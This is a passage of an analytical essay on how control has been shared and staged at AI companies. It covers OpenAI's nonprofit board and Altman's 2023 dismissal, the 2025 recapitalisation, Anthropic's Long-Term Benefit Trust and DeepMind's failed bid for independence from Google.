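Musk might have refused to sign. According to Quartz, Altman testified that Musk was generally unwilling to trust others with important decisions and had a rule of joining only ventures he controlled. If that is right, no draft with a firm deadline would have satisfied him, however generous its other terms. The others would then have had to look for money elsewhere, which they soon did anyway.

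## How shared and staged control has worked at AI companies

After Musk left, OpenAI had to raise billions of dollars from investors without letting them decide what happened to AGI. Anthropic later faced the same problem, and DeepMind's founders faced a version of it inside Google. For each company, it helps to know what it promised in its documents, who could use the power those documents created, what happened when someone tested that power, and what changed afterwards.

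### OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new company that the original nonprofit would control and in which investors and employees could hold stakes (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would belong to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's charter came first, even if they lost money.

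Only the nonprofit's board could use this power. In 2019 its eight members were three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders, including Zilis. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote the directors out, and they chose their own successors.

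No one person had control under these rules, but much depended on who was on the board. Three outside directors left in 2023 and the others did not replace them, leaving three employees and three outsiders. The outsiders could no longer win a vote without an employee's support. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

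### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Fan and Nguyen, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, quote its explanation that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, voted for the dismissal. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

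The dismissal was legally effective. The board appointed an interim chief executive and two days later replaced her with another. But the board had warned almost nobody, and it gave staff and investors no examples of what Altman had concealed. The people whose help it needed therefore had to choose sides without knowing what the dispute was about.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers OpenAI used. On Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. In a letter that Sutskever also signed, OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned, and said Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone. *OpenAI's Fault Lines* (Collins-Burke, 2025) reports that roughly 730 of 770 employees (95%) signed.

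If all the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft had gone, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with valuable models and almost nobody to work on them. Microsoft would have had the staff, the computers and a licence to the models.

Many of the staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. Some were no doubt loyal to him, and others probably just wanted to keep their jobs. The directors had given them no reason to support his removal.

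Altman returned after four days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, although D'Angelo stayed. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the affair. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The review also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

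OpenAI's staff showed that Musk was right about the power to leave, but they used it to restore Sam Altman as chief executive. A plan that relies on employees to check a founder could fail because they may side with him.

The board had the right to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but under a threat of mass resignation it could not make the dismissal last a week. The directors may have been wrong to dismiss him, and such a threat is a sensible check on a board that makes a bad mistake. However, it would have worked just as well against a good decision.

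OpenAI's board also seems to have known less about the company than it needed to. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, Altman was able to release OpenAI's most important product without consulting the board that was supposed to control him.

### The investors' terms and Musk's bid

The new board soon faced pressure from investors. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company within two years. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* explains that the investors wanted shares without any cap on profits.

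In December OpenAI proposed the change investors wanted. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have lost control of AGI. The 2019 arrangement allowed this because it protected the nonprofit's control from investors but relied on the nonprofit's own directors not to give it up. OpenAI had also written in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

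On 10 February 2025, while the plan was pending, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*, reports that Altman replied "No thank you" on X and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. OpenAI's board formally rejected the bid that week.

Nonprofit control helped OpenAI resist Musk's bid. Someone trying to buy an ordinary company can make an offer directly to its shareholders and replace the directors if enough shareholders sell. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders for Musk to approach, and its directors had no duty to take the highest price. They could turn him down if they believed his ownership would be bad for the mission.

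It was an easy test, though, because Altman and the directors wanted the same thing. Altman answered in public before the board did, and in a message to staff he said what the board was going to say. A harder test would be an offer that the chief executive wanted to accept and the board thought dangerous.

The bid mattered more for its effect on the price of the restructuring. If OpenAI was going to buy out the nonprofit's control, someone had to value that control, and Musk's offer was reportedly much higher than the figure Altman had in mind. Nolan notes that California could have blocked the deal if it thought the nonprofit was getting too little. Altman suspected that Musk was only trying to slow down a competitor, but even if he was right, the offer made it harder to put a low value on control of OpenAI.

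### The attorneys general step in

A charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue its directors, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. OpenAI answered to two of them, Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it had incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it had its offices.

In April 2025 a group of legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees asked both to stop the plan. Their open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), listed six safeguards that OpenAI might lose:

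1. The company's mission came before profit.
2. The attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to the mission.
3. Investors' profits had a cap.
4. Most of the board was independent.
5. Any AGI would belong to the nonprofit.
6. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

The letter said the plan would end the first two and, by default, the fifth. The plan would reportedly remove the cap as well, and OpenAI had not explained what would happen to the other two.

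The letter's best argument was that only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and shareholders will rarely sue because a company was too keen to make money. The letter also quoted Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he had presented most of these safeguards as reasons to trust OpenAI. The signatories reasonably asked why the same safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

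OpenAI gave up the plan in May. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* quotes OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, as saying that the decision to keep the nonprofit in control followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The letter may have helped, but unlike its signatories, the attorneys general could object in court.

Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that a majority of ordinary shares would give OpenAI's nonprofit control "at least for a while", since the company could issue more shares and dilute its stake. He thought a separate class of stock with the right to elect a majority of the board would be more stable.

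### The October 2025 settlement

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that changed who owned the company. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*, so employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

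The foundation has slightly less stock than Microsoft but far more power, because it alone can appoint and remove every director of the company. It holds this power through a special class of stock, much as Dorff had suggested. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its whole 26% stake. Bracy campaigned for California's intervention and now wants the federal securities regulator to look at the arrangement too. For someone worried about sole control, separating control from ownership is a strength, because the foundation can sell shares to pay for its charitable work without giving up any votes.

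The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization, in return for conditions. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes concessions on the use of charitable assets, on safety and on keeping OpenAI in California. Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with California, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters.

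This preserved part of what the letter listed. The nonprofit kept control, and the attorneys general kept some power to enforce its duties, but the cap on profits disappeared. The promise that AGI would belong to the nonprofit was also weaker, because Microsoft's new licence covered models developed after AGI.

### OpenAI at the end of 2026

The foundation's main weakness is that it shares most of its directors with the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the settlement, counts 11 directors on the foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. If the foundation wanted to dismiss the company's board, those nine would have to vote on their own dismissal.

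One of the two is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026. California's memorandum had given the foundation a year to add a director who was not on the company's board, and *OpenAI Report Card* complains that the foundation took until about six weeks before the deadline to do so. The complaint is fair, but without the deadline the seat might still be empty.

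It is also uncertain how the safety committee would use its power. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can then step in. The committee does not appear to have publicly overruled him. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI governs itself because it has to publish so little. She thought the settlement was better than the original plan, but that directors who serve on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

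A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that the foundation's directors are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. He doubted that the current directors would do anything drastic soon, since Altman had selected them, but said their successors might be less friendly. Critics who think the foundation is too close to the company and those who think it answers to nobody can both be right, because a small board that picks its own members may defer to the company at first and become unpredictable 20 years later.

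Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. The next month it added the heads of two banks to its board, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Public shareholders would have no say over who sits on the board, but they could still influence OpenAI because it would need to persuade them to buy its shares. The investors of 2024 also had no board seats when they nearly ended nonprofit control.

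### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is the closest working example of staged control. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021 and wrote an early version of this kind of control into their first investment documents. In 2023 they replaced that version with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds special Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it could elect was to rise from one of five to two, and then to three.

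Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* defends the gradual start with the usual argument for staged control, that a young company works best with simple governance and few people to consult, but needs more checks as it matures and affects more outsiders. Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not ready to recommend to others.

The case differs from OpenAI's in 2017 because control was passing to trustees from a group of founders and investors, not from one dominant founder. It can show whether the triggers worked and whether the trustees used their rights, but not whether someone like Musk would have stepped aside.

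Either a date or a sum of money could trigger the last step. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the clause, under which the trust would gain its final seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first, so the trust gained the right to the seat in November 2024, two and a half years before the fixed date. This is good evidence for using more than one trigger, because Anthropic grew much faster than a drafter in 2023 could have counted on, and a date alone would have left the old arrangement in place until 2027.

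The trust was slow to use the rights it gained.

| Step | When the right was due | When Anthropic announced a director |
|---|---|---|
| First director | 2023 | May 2024 (Jay Kreps) |
| Second director | July 2024 | May 2025 (Reed Hastings) |
| Majority of the board | November 2024 | April 2026 (Vas Narasimhan) |

The charter gave the trust a right to fill seats but set no deadline. Musk's plan of September 2017 also lacked one. At Anthropic, nobody seems to have blocked the appointments. The trustees had other jobs, two of the original five left within a year, and finding a qualified, independent director probably takes time. But because of the delay, the trust's announced choices did not make up a majority of the board for 17 months after control had passed on paper.

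The majority announced in April 2026 required four of the board's seven seats, but Anthropic had publicly described only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan as the trust's appointees. Commenters on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that the fourth was probably Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. She already held her seat when it came under the trust's control in 2024, and the trust had not replaced her. The other possibility is Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined the board in February 2026.

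The trust has therefore chosen at least three directors. Kreps left on 22 May, 38 days after the announcement, and by the commenters' count the remaining six directors were split three to three. The March 2025 version of the charter gave the chief executive a second vote to break ties, except when he had a conflict of interest. If that clause still applied, Dario Amodei could have settled most disputes himself until the trust filled the vacancy.

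The same version allowed some decisions to require the support of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. For those decisions, a majority of three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%) would not be enough without the investors' director. Anthropic had not published the list of decisions, so this may have been a minor protection for investors, but a drafter should check that a promised majority is large enough to make the important decisions.

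### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic let its shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent if enough shareholders agreed. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, call this a "failsafe" against the trustees. They were the company's lawyers and designed the trust, so their account is likely to be sympathetic, but it is reasonable to want some check on trustees who choose their own successors.

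Critics replied that shareholders are the people the trust is supposed to resist. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the shareholders' power could keep trustees quiet even if nobody used it, and that the public could not judge the danger while Anthropic kept the thresholds secret.

ailabwatch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, later obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and published them. From November 2025, changing the trust's rights in the charter took either 85% of all the votes or a combination of 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the first investors' and 75% of the other investors'. Three-quarters of the board also had to agree. On a board of seven that means six directors, so any two could have stopped the change.

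This was stronger protection than the critics had feared, provided that at least two of the trust's directors were willing to defend it. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, held no voting shares. But the separate agreement that sets out the trustees' duties and powers remained unpublished, and ailabwatch thought most of the remaining danger came from that agreement.

Anthropic changed the structure again before it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, now holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that a majority of the members, meaning any four of the seven, decides how to vote that share. The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' share largely determines who fills the other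 three seats.

Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic has no single person in control under these terms. Dario Amodei has one of seven votes at Founder LLC. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss him directly, but they could replace any of their four directors who refused to dismiss him.

They would be taking a risk if they tried. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders hold a special class of stock that votes only on certain matters. So if Amodei's colleagues backed him as firmly as OpenAI's staff backed Altman, they could use their votes instead of threatening to resign.

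The founders' special share lapses once most of them have gone, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company after that, though probably not until long after the technology has become extremely powerful. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower to replace the whole board. Because this second stage of staged control depends on the founders' departure, AGI may well come first.

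The trustees may also lack the information they need to know when to act. They can ask Anthropic for whatever they reasonably need, but the company may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before choosing new trustees. These arrangements don't put the trustees under the company's control, but they do give it some influence over who oversees it. After the listing, Daniela Amodei was to sit on the board's nominating committee. Stock-exchange rules normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

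Neil Buddy Shah, the chairman, is the only one of Anthropic's first five trustees who remains. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October 2026 that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the security expert Richard Fontaine and Shah. All four are distinguished, but none made his name in technical AI safety. Christiano, an original trustee who did make his name in that field, now sits on OpenAI's foundation board.

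The trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management. The two may always have agreed, or the trustees may have changed decisions in private. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on a few trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had also seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. If management can make that decision alone, a majority of the board may learn of it too late, as OpenAI's directors apparently did with ChatGPT.

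### DeepMind's talks with Google

When DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold their company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that an ethics board would oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the board's members or rules. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023), the board first met at SpaceX, and Musk, who was a member, left thinking it was useless.

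DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking a firmer arrangement. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had asked for the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. At a staff retreat in 2017, DeepMind's leaders said the company would become a "global interest company". Google ended the talks in 2021, and Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

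DeepMind's founders failed because they had sold the company before they had a binding agreement. After the sale, Google owned the code and the computers and paid the bills. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. The founders could still have resigned, but they would have left their life's work behind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of both.

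Independence from Google would not necessarily have distributed control of DeepMind. With a weak board and no effective owner, DeepMind might have given Hassabis more power than he had as a Google executive. The others at OpenAI feared this in 2017, although Hassabis was asking for outside oversight at about the time Musk was asking for a majority.

### Drafting, information and bargaining power

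Better drafting would have fixed some of these failures with little effort. OpenAI's 2019 structure needed a rule that the directors could not give up the nonprofit's control without an outsider's consent, and a deadline for filling empty seats. Anthropic's charter needed the same deadline. DeepMind's founders needed a signed agreement before the sale that named the ethics board's members and set out its powers.

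Lack of information did the most damage in the first days of the 2023 crisis. The directors say they could not rely on what Altman told them, and they told everyone else almost nothing. A board considering dismissing a chief executive should have its own access to staff and records, an explanation it can publish within hours, and a successor who has already agreed to serve. These might not have prevented Altman's return, but some of the 730 employees who threatened to quit would surely have hesitated if they had known what the directors knew.

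Bargaining power was the hardest problem, and well-drafted clauses would have helped less with it than with the others. Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff, the 2024 investors could ask for their money back, and Google could refuse DeepMind. None of them had a formal right to make the decision in question, but they could impose serious consequences on the people who did. A board is stronger if it has a year's money in reserve and more than one supplier of computers, and weaker if its staff stand to lose a lot of money whenever it acts. The attorneys general were effective in 2025 largely because OpenAI could not hire them away or do without their approval.

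These explanations overlap. With more information, OpenAI's staff might have supported the board, and Microsoft's job offer would then have mattered less. A better contract with Microsoft might also have made the offer matter less, but neither possibility can be tested.

Three companies are too few to show how often shared control works. Suppose that boards like OpenAI's would win 80% of their confrontations with a chief executive. One in five would still lose the first, so a single defeat is weak evidence of how such boards usually fare. Anthropic's trust has had no public confrontation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would work in one. The cases are also not independent, because many of the same people moved between the companies, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon financed much of the field.

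These cases also don't include the situation that worried Brockman and Sutskever. None of the companies had announced an AGI when its arrangement came under strain, and no founder with a majority of the votes reached an agreed date for giving up that majority.
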